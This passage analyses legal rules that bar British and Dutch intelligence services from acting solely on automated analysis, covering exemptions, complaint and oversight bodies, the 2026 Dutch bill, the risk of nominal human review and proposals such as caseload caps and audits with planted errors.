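An analyst who approves flags without reading the files does not break a sole-basis rule if an exception covers the decision. When an analyst does break the rule, the breach has consequences only if somebody can prove it, and secrecy prevents most of the people affected from complaining. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on oversight bodies and the records they can inspect.

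### Decisions that a law authorises

Section 96(2) of the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets a British intelligence service take a significant decision about a person by software alone if the law requires or authorises the decision, the person has consented to it being automated, or the service takes it while considering, making or performing a contract with that person.

The exception for decisions authorised by law could be very wide. MI5 may act only within the functions Parliament has given it, so in a loose sense a law authorises everything it lawfully does. If that were enough, section 96(1) would forbid only decisions that were already unlawful. A service could point out that the exception requires a law to authorise "the decision" and does not mention software. The traveller's lawyer would answer that the subsection opens with "such a decision", meaning an entirely automated one, so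 a law must authorise the service to decide in that way. This is the better reading because it lets the ban cover decisions that would otherwise be lawful. But the Act does not specify how explicit the authorising law must be.

When a service relies on this exception, it must notify the person affected as soon as reasonably practicable under section 97, the *Right to intervene in automated decision-making*. The person then has a month to ask the service to reconsider, or to take a new decision that is not entirely automated, and can send supporting information. The service has another month to consider the request and reply in writing.

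Unlike the American law on benefit matches, the section does not suspend the decision while the service considers the request. If the traveller sent proof of his job on 10 March, the service could wait until 9 April to answer, long after he had flown home. The service must consider the request but need not grant it.

Section 97 does not cover decisions based on consent or a contract. An intelligence service could therefore reject job applicants by software alone, without telling them or reconsidering the decision. This is easy to defend when the software applies a pass mark to a reasoning test, but much harder when a model scores how trustworthy an applicant seems. Consent is also a questionable basis, because a person who would lose a post by refusing has little real choice. The EU's equivalent rule for the police has no exception for consent, but Parliament kept one for the intelligence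 services.

### The national security exemption

Section 110 of the same Act exempts an intelligence service from section 97 when safeguarding national security requires the exemption. The exemption covers the whole chapter on individual rights, which also includes the ban in section 96.

The case for an exemption is much stronger for the duty to notify than for the ban on acting solely on automated analysis. A letter telling a courier that software has identified him could ruin an investigation. Having an analyst look at his file reveals nothing to him, so secrecy cannot justify skipping the review. To skip it, the service would have to argue that it had too little time or too many flags to review, and how many it can review depends partly on how many analysts it employs.

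A service can rely on the exemption without asking a minister. If it expects a challenge, a minister can sign a certificate under section 111. The certificate is conclusive evidence that national security requires the exemption, and it may describe the data in general terms and cover data the service has not yet collected. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing it.

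Such appeals can succeed. In 2001 a tribunal quashed a certificate issued under an earlier Act after the MP Norman Baker had asked whether MI5 held data on him. The certificate allowed MI5 to refuse to answer any such request without considering whether answering it would do harm. But Baker knew that MI5 had not answered his request, while someone who never receives a section 97 notice has nothing comparable to appeal.

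A service has little reason to take a decision that would trigger section 97. If it gives an analyst an opportunity to intervene, the decision is no longer entirely automated and the section does not apply. If it leaves the analyst out for reasons of national security, the same reasons will usually excuse it from sending the notice. The right therefore applies mainly to decisions that are fully automated, authorised by law and not sensitive, and an intelligence service probably takes few of those.

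### People who do not know about the flag

The claimants in the leading rulings on automated decisions knew about the decisions against them. A lender had turned OQ down, and a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract. Both could therefore ask why and challenge the answer in court.

A traveller who is refused entry knows about the refusal and can challenge it under immigration law, but the officer's file may contain only a report that doesn't mention software. Someone whose phone an intelligence service taps, or whose name stays on a watch list, may not know about the measure at all. Published rulings are a poor guide to how often intelligence services break a sole-basis rule, because people can't bring a case unless they know enough about what happened.

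Organisations can sometimes sue without an affected individual, as the Ligue des droits humains did over passenger data. Such a case tests whether the legislation is adequate, but does not establish how a particular analyst handled a batch of flags.

The Netherlands has a duty of notification that might help some people. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) explains that the minister must in principle examine after five years whether a service can inform people against whom it used certain special powers. Analysing data already on file is not a special power, so a flag from that analysis would not by itself lead to a notification. A person notified of a wiretap would not necessarily learn that software had suggested it.

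### Complaint bodies in Britain and the Netherlands

In Britain, someone who suspects a breach of the data protection rules can complain to the ICO, but the national security exemption can also remove the regulator's powers to demand information and inspect premises. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints against the intelligence services, is better equipped for secret cases because it can examine classified evidence without showing it to the complainant. It can also award compensation and order a service to destroy records. Complainants do not have to prove that a service was interested in them.

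When a complaint fails, the tribunal normally says only that it has made no determination in the complainant's favour. The traveller could not tell from this whether MI5 had never heard of him or had flagged him lawfully. He would also have to persuade the tribunal that his complaint was worth investigating, which is hard when he knows only that he was refused entry and merely suspects why.

The tribunal can be severe when it has the facts. In January 2023 it held that MI5 had unlawfully kept data for years despite knowing of serious failings in its systems. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International brought the case after information about the failings emerged in other litigation.

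In the Netherlands, a complainant normally goes to the responsible minister first and then to the complaints department of the CTIVD. The department's decisions are binding, and it can order a service to end an investigation or destroy data. According to the CTIVD, its complaints and supervisory departments both have direct access to the services' systems. The services' staff must answer their questions, under oath if necessary. If the traveller had complained, an investigator could therefore look up the flag and ask the analyst about it.

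The 2026 bill would keep a complaints department but remove the ordinary rights to object to and appeal against decisions made under its section on automation. Article 18 of the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* exempts those decisions from the General Administrative Law Act, which provides these rights. Candidates refused a clearance could still object and appeal under the Act, but a traveller could not use it to challenge the minister's approval of the software or the way the service used the software.

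If the service disagrees with a binding ruling by the new oversight body, the government can have a judge decide the dispute, as Rijksoverheid explained when the consultation opened. The person whose data is at issue will usually not know about the dispute.

### The dispute over bulk data

The Dutch overseers have shown that they can stop automated analysis before it produces any flags. The intelligence services want to run such analysis on metadata from bulk interception, which records who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. In April 2026 the services could not use this power at all.

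The ministers responsible gave the reason in the vaste commissie voor Binnenlandse Zaken's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of written questions from the lower house. The services and their overseers, the TIB and the CTIVD, disagreed about the legal basis for how the services wanted to use the power. The services evidently considered existing law sufficient, and the overseers disagreed. The ministers did not give either side's legal reasoning, but called the situation worrying because it made the services less effective at detecting known and unknown threats.

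The overseers have leverage because permission to use bulk interception lapses if the TIB finds that the minister granted it unlawfully. The ministers said that talks were under way. If these failed, they could wait for a binding ruling by the TIB or the CTIVD and appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, under a temporary act that expires on 1 July 2028. In the longer term, they wanted parliament to settle the question in the new intelligence law. The general power to automate in the 2026 bill could settle it in the services' favour, subject to any requirements the bill sets for bulk data.

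While a dispute of this kind lasts, it protects people by preventing any flags from bulk metadata, correct or not. The services may therefore miss a courier whom the analysis would have found. A sole-basis rule allows the analysis but restricts what a service may do with the results. This is a better compromise if somebody can check that the service obeys the rule.

The CTIVD would have to make that check, and outside the temporary act its findings on lawfulness generally do not bind the ministers. According to the annual report, the ministers disagreed when the CTIVD concluded that the services had no adequate legal basis for certain partnerships with companies on cyber security. The CTIVD began telling the services' leaders this in December 2023 and had to take its concerns to parliament in February 2025. The services later promised policy rules for early 2026. The ministers could also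 dispute a finding that analysts were approving flags without assessing them.

The CTIVD is also still finding out what software the services use. In September 2025 it announced an exploratory inquiry into AI and automated data analysis. It planned to form a general picture and estimate the risks to citizens before deciding whether to examine the lawfulness of the services' use of these tools. The exploratory inquiry was therefore not designed to judge how analysts treated individual flags.

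Oversight is also limited by national borders. The CTIVD told the government that national overseers cannot investigate how a foreign service collected its data, and may not discuss such matters with each other. It called this a gap. The ministers disagreed, since each country has its own law and overseer, and they ruled out the exchange of state secrets between overseers. Their answer does not solve the problem of foreign reports based only on a software score. The CTIVD can read such a report, and the partner service's overseer may be able to find the score, but neither overseer can link the report to the score.

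Practical problems can matter as much as legal ones. From July 2024 until the autumn of 2025, the services could not fully use the temporary act because of difficulties with the CTIVD's premises, according to the Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota beantwoording Kamervragen Invoeringstoets Tijdelijk wet* (2026). An overseer that needs secure premises also needs enough staff to do its work.

### Responses to the 2026 bill

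The TIB and the CTIVD submitted a joint response to the bill on 9 September 2026. In its summary, the CTIVD (2026) called the proposal "not in balance" because it widens the services' powers while keeping safeguards the same or reducing them. The two bodies questioned whether several parts of the bill, including the use of automation such as AI, were necessary and proportionate. They welcomed the legal duty to have internal compliance and audit functions, but wanted guarantees that these would be independent and effective.

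They also objected that ministers could delegate more decisions to the services, which would distance parliament from those decisions as well. This objection applies to AI because Article 27 lets the minister delegate decisions to the head of the service, and its list of exceptions does not include the approval of risk applications. The head of the AIVD could therefore approve the AIVD's own software. The service would have to publish the delegation or report it to the new oversight body, but that is a weaker check than approval by someone outside the service.

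The bill would merge the TIB and the CTIVD into a single body, the College van Toetsing en Toezicht. The current overseers consider its proposed budget and staff too small, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026). The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, has called the proposed oversight "robust".

Bert Hubert, a former AIVD employee and former overseer according to EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet* (2026), has criticised the bill more harshly. He wrote that it contains no extra oversight, because the merged body would have 30 per cent fewer members and could no longer supervise much of what its predecessors do. He also reads Article 188 as allowing the body to halt an operation unless the operation is important.

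Hubert's most relevant objection is that the body would have to assess each request for permission separately, using only what the service had submitted, and could not take earlier unlawful conduct into account. That would make nominal review much harder to detect. A single request based on a flag may look sound if it includes a paragraph of reasons and an analyst's name. Only a comparison with earlier requests would show that they contained nearly the same paragraph.

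Privacy First (2026), one of two campaign groups that concentrated on fundamental rights, wants the government to withdraw the bill or revise it thoroughly. It argued that the bill does not limit and specify many powers well enough for people to foresee their effects. It also raised objections about AI, notification and the right to complain. The argument about foreseeability fits the rules on AI well, because they use undefined phrases such as "customary" use and leave much to later decrees.

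Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, warned of infringements of citizens' rights. Both groups feared that the bill would allow experiments with AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe inlichtingenwet onder vuur om massa-surveillance* (2026). The bill's text gives some grounds for this fear, because the precautions for risk applications do not apply when a service is developing its own capabilities. However, the ban on measures based only on automated results has no exception for experiments. A service could try out an untested model on real data, but could not lawfully take a measure against the traveller based only on the model's output.

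The government's main argument for the bill is that the services need to respond faster to Russian, Chinese and terrorist threats. Rijksoverheid gave the example of hacking operations, each of which now needs a separate check in advance. The government has also promised safeguards, including an oversight body that can stop unlawful investigations. A body with that power would enforce a sole-basis rule better than one whose findings ministers can reject. How much better would depend on its staff and on how judges interpret the exception that Hubert criticised.

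Overseers with too many requests and too little time can also review less carefully, much like the analyst with two hundred flags. The TIB has sometimes taken more than four weeks to assess a request under the temporary act, and the ministers wanted to give it a statutory deadline. The TIB saw disadvantages in this, and members of the lower house asked how it could avoid poorly reasoned rulings under time pressure.

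Members of parliament raised similar worries in a debate on 3 September. Joost Sneller, whose party D66 is in the government, said that oversight should grow with the services' powers. Stephan van Baarle of the opposition party DENK noted that the TIB had found considerably more requests unlawful in the past year. Even so, Nieuws.nl's *Zorgen in Kamer over toezicht AIVD en MIVD-wet* (2026) reported that the chamber seemed to have no major fundamental objections. The government will decide after the consultation whether to change the text.

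### Records that could prove nominal review

Whatever powers the new body receives, it can act against nominal review only if the services keep suitable records. Article 17 of the bill requires them to record, among other things, their use of operational powers, many disclosures of personal data and their use of risk applications. The stated purpose is to hold the services effectively accountable for obeying the law. A decree must specify which actions they have to record.

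The list does not match the acts that Article 36 forbids a service to base solely on automated results. It includes the relevant disclosures but not the start of an investigation. It also covers only risk applications, although the ban extends to ordinary software. The article itself does not require a service to link one record to another, so an inspector might see that the AIVD ran a travel model on Monday and sent the border police a report on Tuesday, but be unable to tell whether the model had prompted the report.

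To establish that an analyst's review was nominal, an overseer would need most of the following:

- every flag the software produced, including those the analyst rejected, with the version of the software and what the analyst saw on the screen
- the documents the analyst opened for each flag, with times, and any searches outside the file
- the analyst's decision and reasons, with a history of the text that separates the analyst's words from the software's
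- the number of flags each analyst had to clear in a shift, and who had permission to stop or change a report
- the results of planted cases, and an independent estimate of how many flags were false
- the report that left the service, linked to the original flag, and what the recipient did with it

Suppose the records show that an analyst forwarded all two hundred flags in three hours, an average of 54 seconds each, but opened only thirty of the files. There is hardly any innocent explanation for forwarding the other 170 unopened. If the analyst opened every file for about 54 seconds, the evidence against the analyst is weaker, because some flags are easy and the analyst may have already known some of the people. The overseer would then need the planted cases as well as an override rate to find out whether the analyst noticed anything in that time.

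A British inspector would need to concentrate on different records, because section 96 requires only an opportunity to intervene. Proof that an analyst had no permission to stop the reports would establish a breach, and evidence of an impossible workload might, but proof that the analyst never opened the files would not.

To check whether an analyst was right to clear someone, the overseer needs the file the decision was based on, but an innocent person would rather the service deleted it. A service could keep complete files for a random sample of the people flagged and only the log entries for everyone else, and give the overseer sole access to those files once the analysts had finished with them.

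The services also have to make the records at the time. In an investigation into a suspected leak at the office of the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator, the CTIVD found that AIVD managers had passed personal data to that office orally, outside the channels the law provides. The AIVD recorded this only four years later. If a manager passed on the traveller's name in the same way, the overseer would have no report to link to the flag. A decree under Article 17 could deal with such gaps by presuming that nobody assessed a flag unless a record from the time shows that someone did.

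## Arguments over whether the rule constrains analysts

Better records could show whether analysts assess the flags they pass on. There is a separate dispute over whether a sole-basis rule gives them any reason to do so. Critics think the rule changes almost nothing, or even makes matters worse, while defenders credit it with preventing abuses that services have so far had little reason to attempt.

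### The case that the rule does little

The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence services already put a person between the software and the measure.
2. The law demands little of that person.
3. People tend to follow the machine.
4. Nobody outside the service can check what the person did.

If all four claims are true, the rule makes no difference to the traveller. An analyst would glance at the flag on him and pass it on, the law would treat that glance as a decision, and no inspector would learn how brief it was.

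The little public information about the Dutch services mostly supports the claim that people are already involved. For CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), inspectors studied a selection of bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to the services. Staff searched these datasets for specific details, such as the user of a telephone number, so presumably somebody had already decided whom to look for. But the services also hold the passenger data that airlines must give the Dutch border police. The CTIVD notes that analysing such data can reveal threats the services did not know about. That kind of analysis is much closer to how software found the traveller, but the cases the inspectors studied involved simpler data.

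Human review is also only current practice, and it may not last. Services need analysts to check flags because so many are wrong. If the software improves until reviewers mainly slow it down, somebody will propose removing them, and the rule will then forbid something a service wants to do. The law may also be one reason for the practice, since British and Dutch services have worked under sole-basis rules since 2018.

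The minimum human involvement the law requires varies by country. Britain requires only an opportunity to intervene, while the Dutch bill requires a human to have "assessed" certain results. The Dutch government's scientific council, the WRR, recommended going further in its 2016 report *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving*. It wanted the ban on automated decisions to include cases where a human formally decides but in fact never departs from the computer's advice. Neither the 2017 Act nor the 2026 bill contains such a clause.

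According to the AI Justice Atlas (2026), an Oxford University project, Dutch criminal courts allowed number-plate recognition because human authorities had made the relevant decisions, but held that a facial recognition hit was not enough evidence by itself. Requiring further evidence constrains the police more than requiring a human decision, because they cannot meet it by having an officer look at the hit.

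The sceptic's premise that people follow the machine is too strong. Reviewers of European passenger data rejected five in six hits, and the West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice that they could check. But the sceptic needs to show only that a service cannot count on its analysts to catch the particular flags that are wrong, and the experiments support that.

Outside inspectors may be unable to check whether an analyst relied on data after consulting it. The CTIVD's inspectors found several cases in which staff could still open restricted datasets after losing permission. But the logs did not reliably show whether someone who had consulted data was entitled to it at the time, or whether that person used the data after the search. An inspector might therefore see that an analyst had called up a traveller's bookings but not whether the bookings contributed to the report.

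The CTIVD recommended better logs and a study of data lineage, which means tracing each piece of data from its origin to the reports that rely on it. In the AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the two responsible ministers accepted both recommendations with reservations. The logs' detail will depend on what is technically feasible, and the ministers want to weigh the insight from data lineage against the storage it needs. Lineage could help the Dutch rule more than most changes to its wording, because it could show whether a report on the traveller rested on anything besides the software's result.

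The sceptical argument is therefore strongest against the British rule, because even perfect records of nominal review would usually reveal no breach of it.

### Green's claim that such rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, considers these rules harmful as well as weak. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. Twenty restricted only "solely" automated decisions, so an agency could satisfy their wording with a nominal human review. Others stressed that officials could override the software, or required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

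In his view, the harm comes from the reassurance that a human will check every result. An agency can give this answer when critics object that a tool is inaccurate or biased, and legislators may then approve the tool without settling whether it is good enough to use. If reviewers miss the errors, the public has a flawed tool that it might otherwise have rejected, and the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewers.

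In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way when it allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method of weighting the factors secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and said the score must not determine the sentence.

The EU ruling on passenger data is a better test of Green's claim. Human review helped make a very inaccurate system lawful. But the Court of Justice also set conditions for the review that protect innocent passengers if states obey them, so the reassurance from human review was not entirely false.

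Green's claim also depends on what would have happened without a promise of human review. The promise did harm if parliament would otherwise have refused to allow the software, but if the service would have used it anyway, even weak review may be better than none. American policy lost its ban on automated entry decisions in June 2026 while agencies went on using AI, which suggests intelligence agencies do not much need the promise in order to use AI. The promise probably matters more while a bill is under debate. The Dutch government, for example, is offering new safeguards for AI together with wider powers, and members of parliament may accept the powers because of the safeguards.

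### Elish and the analyst who takes the blame

Green's worry about blame has a precedent in research on industrial accidents. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person operating an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology, because people blame the nearest human for a failure that this person could barely control.

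One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Elish argues that other people had created the conditions for the operators' mistakes.

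She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but they did not charge the company.

An analyst who sees the traveller's score of 84, but not how often such scores are wrong, is in much the same position as the operators. If the refusal becomes a scandal, the service can name the analyst, which will draw attention away from the manager who assigned two hundred flags to one shift.

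However, Elish studied public disasters, and a traveller wrongly turned away rarely makes the news. If outsiders cannot see what the analyst did, they can hardly blame the analyst. In intelligence work, the moral crumple zone may therefore do the most harm by making analysts more afraid of clearing a real courier.

Removing the analyst would not solve this, because perhaps nobody would then be accountable for the refusal. It would be better to also record who made the other decisions, such as choosing the threshold, setting the workload and accepting the tool's error rate.

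### The case that the rule does something

Defenders of the rule can reply that it stops a service from automating the whole process, makes a particular person responsible, limits the number of measures to what staff can handle, and gives overseers questions to ask.

The ban on full automation is the most secure of these benefits. Without it, a service could connect its software to the border police's computers and have every flagged traveller refused entry automatically. The general duty to act proportionately might forbid this too, but a lawyer would have to argue that for each system. An inspector can check much more easily whether a system lets anyone intervene.

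Even cursory review can prevent some serious mistakes. If a data error causes the software to flag all 180 passengers on a flight, an analyst will probably notice, even one who would have forwarded the traveller's flag in forty seconds. But read literally, the British rule weakens this protection because it doesn't require the analyst on duty to look at the screen.

A sole-basis rule is less certain to make anyone responsible, since it does not by itself require anyone to sign the decision. Analysts may take more care where a service does hold them responsible. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy. An analyst who expects questions only about missed couriers has no such reason to protect innocent travellers.

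People work more slowly than software, but how much this limits the number of flags passed on depends on how long each review takes, and neither the British nor the Dutch rule sets a minimum. In the earlier example with 5,018 flags in a day, seven analysts who spent forty seconds on each flag could pass on all of them in one eight-hour shift. A limit of this kind would also apply to correct flags, so it would delay action against couriers as well as cabin crew.

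The rule's wording determines what overseers can ask. Under Article 36 of the Dutch bill, an inspector could ask what the service had besides the software's result, and a service that had something else should be able to point to it in the file. Under the British rule, the inspector would ask whether anyone could have stopped the report, and the answer would not explain why it was sent.

The Dutch rule gives overseers a precise question, which at least narrows their search for unlawful acts and helps those with few staff. The Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society, points out in *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a briefing for the Dutch parliament, that checking afterwards can take more work than checking in advance. An overseer who approves requests receives a description of what the service plans to do, but one who checks later has to look for unlawful acts.

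### When the software writes the assessment

Both sides of this argument are mostly thinking of systems that produce scores or matches. Language models can now also write the assessment, but intelligence services publish little about how analysts use these models. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of American analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open sources and answers follow-up questions.

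The Dutch ministers' July letter discusses comparing data, not writing reports. The AIVD and MIVD use bulk datasets to identify targets, map networks and run a first check on people who may be involved in Russian espionage or sabotage. By combining data, the services can link a person to a foreign state or terrorist group, or rule out a link. The ministers argue that this lets the services use telephone taps more sparingly. Such a check might clear the traveller by revealing his employer. But if it used the same data as the software that flagged him, it could seem to confirm the flag without adding any evidence.

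People in the field seem to rely heavily on human oversight. In *Friend and foe* (2026), Veraart and Eski found that ten professionals in and around the Dutch services regarded AI as both indispensable and risky, and relied on legal safeguards, human oversight and gradual experiments to keep its use legitimate. Ten people cannot represent the profession, and the study does not establish how well the oversight works. But the professionals' reliance on it is a reason to take Green's warning about false reassurance seriously.

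The AIVD commissioned a study of how digital technology will change its work by 2035. In *Signalen voor de toekomst*, Wals, Karstens and colleagues (2025) advised the services not to rely blindly on technical intelligence, because human sources will remain indispensable. They also asked whether the services have the expertise to process data with AI. The Rathenau Instituut, which published the study, warned parliament in 2026 that more advanced analysis of large datasets brings more innocent people into view. It said that legislators, overseers and the services were giving this little thought.

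AI-written assessments raise a further problem because they affect how the analyst reasons. A score of 84 marks the traveller as suspicious without giving reasons, so an analyst who has to justify a report must look for them in the traveller's file. A language model's report might already explain that the traveller has flown the couriers' route six times, always stayed one night and twice called a number linked to the armed group. The analyst can agree with each sentence, sign the report and sincerely regard the conclusion as their own.

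An analyst can properly adopt someone else's reasons, but doing so makes nominal review harder to recognise, even for the analyst. Reading a well-argued report takes some effort and feels like assessing the case, although the analyst may have considered only the facts that the model selected. If the model left out a fact such as the person's job, the report will not seem incomplete.

One advantage of a report over a score is that it makes claims someone can check. If a report contains twenty factual claims and one is wrong, an analyst who checks five at random has a one in four chance of finding the error. An analyst who first works out which claims the conclusion depends on, and checks those, will do better if the error affects the conclusion, but neither method will find facts the report left out.

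AI-written reports also weaken the argument that the rule limits how many measures a service can take. An analyst who needs forty minutes to write a report can finish twelve in an eight-hour shift, but one who spends two minutes approving each AI-written report can send out 240. The shortage of people who could write a convincing case has probably protected many innocent people from measures based on weak suspicions, and using a language model removes that protection without breaking any rule.

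A service could return some of the reasoning to the analyst by having the model write two reports, one arguing that the traveller is a courier and the other that he is not. The analyst would have to choose between them and could not simply agree. The second report might mention his job if the model could search the employment register. But a capable model can argue almost anything persuasively, so analysts might choose the better-written report. A service would need to test the method on cases with known answers before relying on it.

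### Possible replacements and additions

Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and run tests of people using the system to show that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Other proposals focus on the reviewer's daily work. The table compares four options.

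| Measure | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval before use | A tool that is too inaccurate, or whose errors reviewers cannot spot | Careless review after approval, and changes in the data or the threat |
| Written reasons for each report | Flags that analysts pass on without opening the file | Reasons copied from a model, and honest mistakes |
| A cap on caseload | Reviews too short to assess anything | Analysts who have enough time but still defer to the software |
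| Audits with planted errors | Analysts who approve false flags or reject true ones | Errors unlike the planted ones, and harm done before the audit |

Testing a tool before use addresses Green's main worry, because somebody has to decide whether the tool is good enough without assuming that analysts will correct it. The ministerial approval in the 2026 bill addresses that worry only partly, because the service need not test how well analysts catch the tool's mistakes. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time could gain approval even if analysts never noticed the 5 per cent it got wrong.

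Public approval is harder to arrange for secret software, but a service could publish what kind of decision a tool supports and how often analysts using it were wrong, while a parliamentary committee or an overseer examined the details in private. Publishing an error rate might help an armed group a little, but much less than publishing the travel pattern the software looks for.

Advance approval suits tools much better than individual flags. The TIB reviews nearly 100 requests a week and deals with about 96 per cent of them within a week of the minister's permission. If it had to approve 5,000 flags a day, it would have the same problem as the analysts, with too many flags to examine carefully. Approval should also expire, because couriers change their routes and software that worked in the spring may not work in the autumn. The WRR proposed limiting large data projects to three to five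 years, planning their evaluation from the start, and setting rules on acceptable margins of error.

When software produced only scores, a duty to give reasons would have been the most attractive addition to the rule. Language models can now write the reasons too, so the duty is mainly useful for giving the affected person or an overseer something specific to challenge.

A cap on caseload is the simplest option to enforce. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has said that the people who oversee Google's automated bans on email accounts also have many cases to review on a tight schedule. If the law allowed each analyst 48 flags a day, ten analysts could review 480 of the 5,018 and would leave 4,538 unread. The service would have to hire more analysts, raise the software's threshold or accept that nobody would look at most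 flags. Each choice has a drawback, and the last two could let couriers through. But managers would have to make that choice, instead of leaving each analyst to make it by hurrying.

Audits with planted errors are the most useful addition because they measure directly whether analysts notice mistakes, while the other three provide only indirect evidence. The audits don't block any measures by themselves, but a legislature could link them to the sole-basis rule. Suppose an analyst approves 40 of 50 test cases involving invented, innocent travellers. The law could presume that the analyst's other approvals that month were nominal and treat those cases as resting solely on automated analysis. The service could then not take measures in those cases until another analyst had properly reviewed the files or someone had found further evidence.

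This would sometimes delay action against a real courier. A service that wrote its own test cases would be tempted to make them easy, so the overseer should write them. The overseer would need people who understand both statistics and intelligence work, and in 2016 the WRR was already urging the CTIVD to strengthen its technical and statistical expertise.
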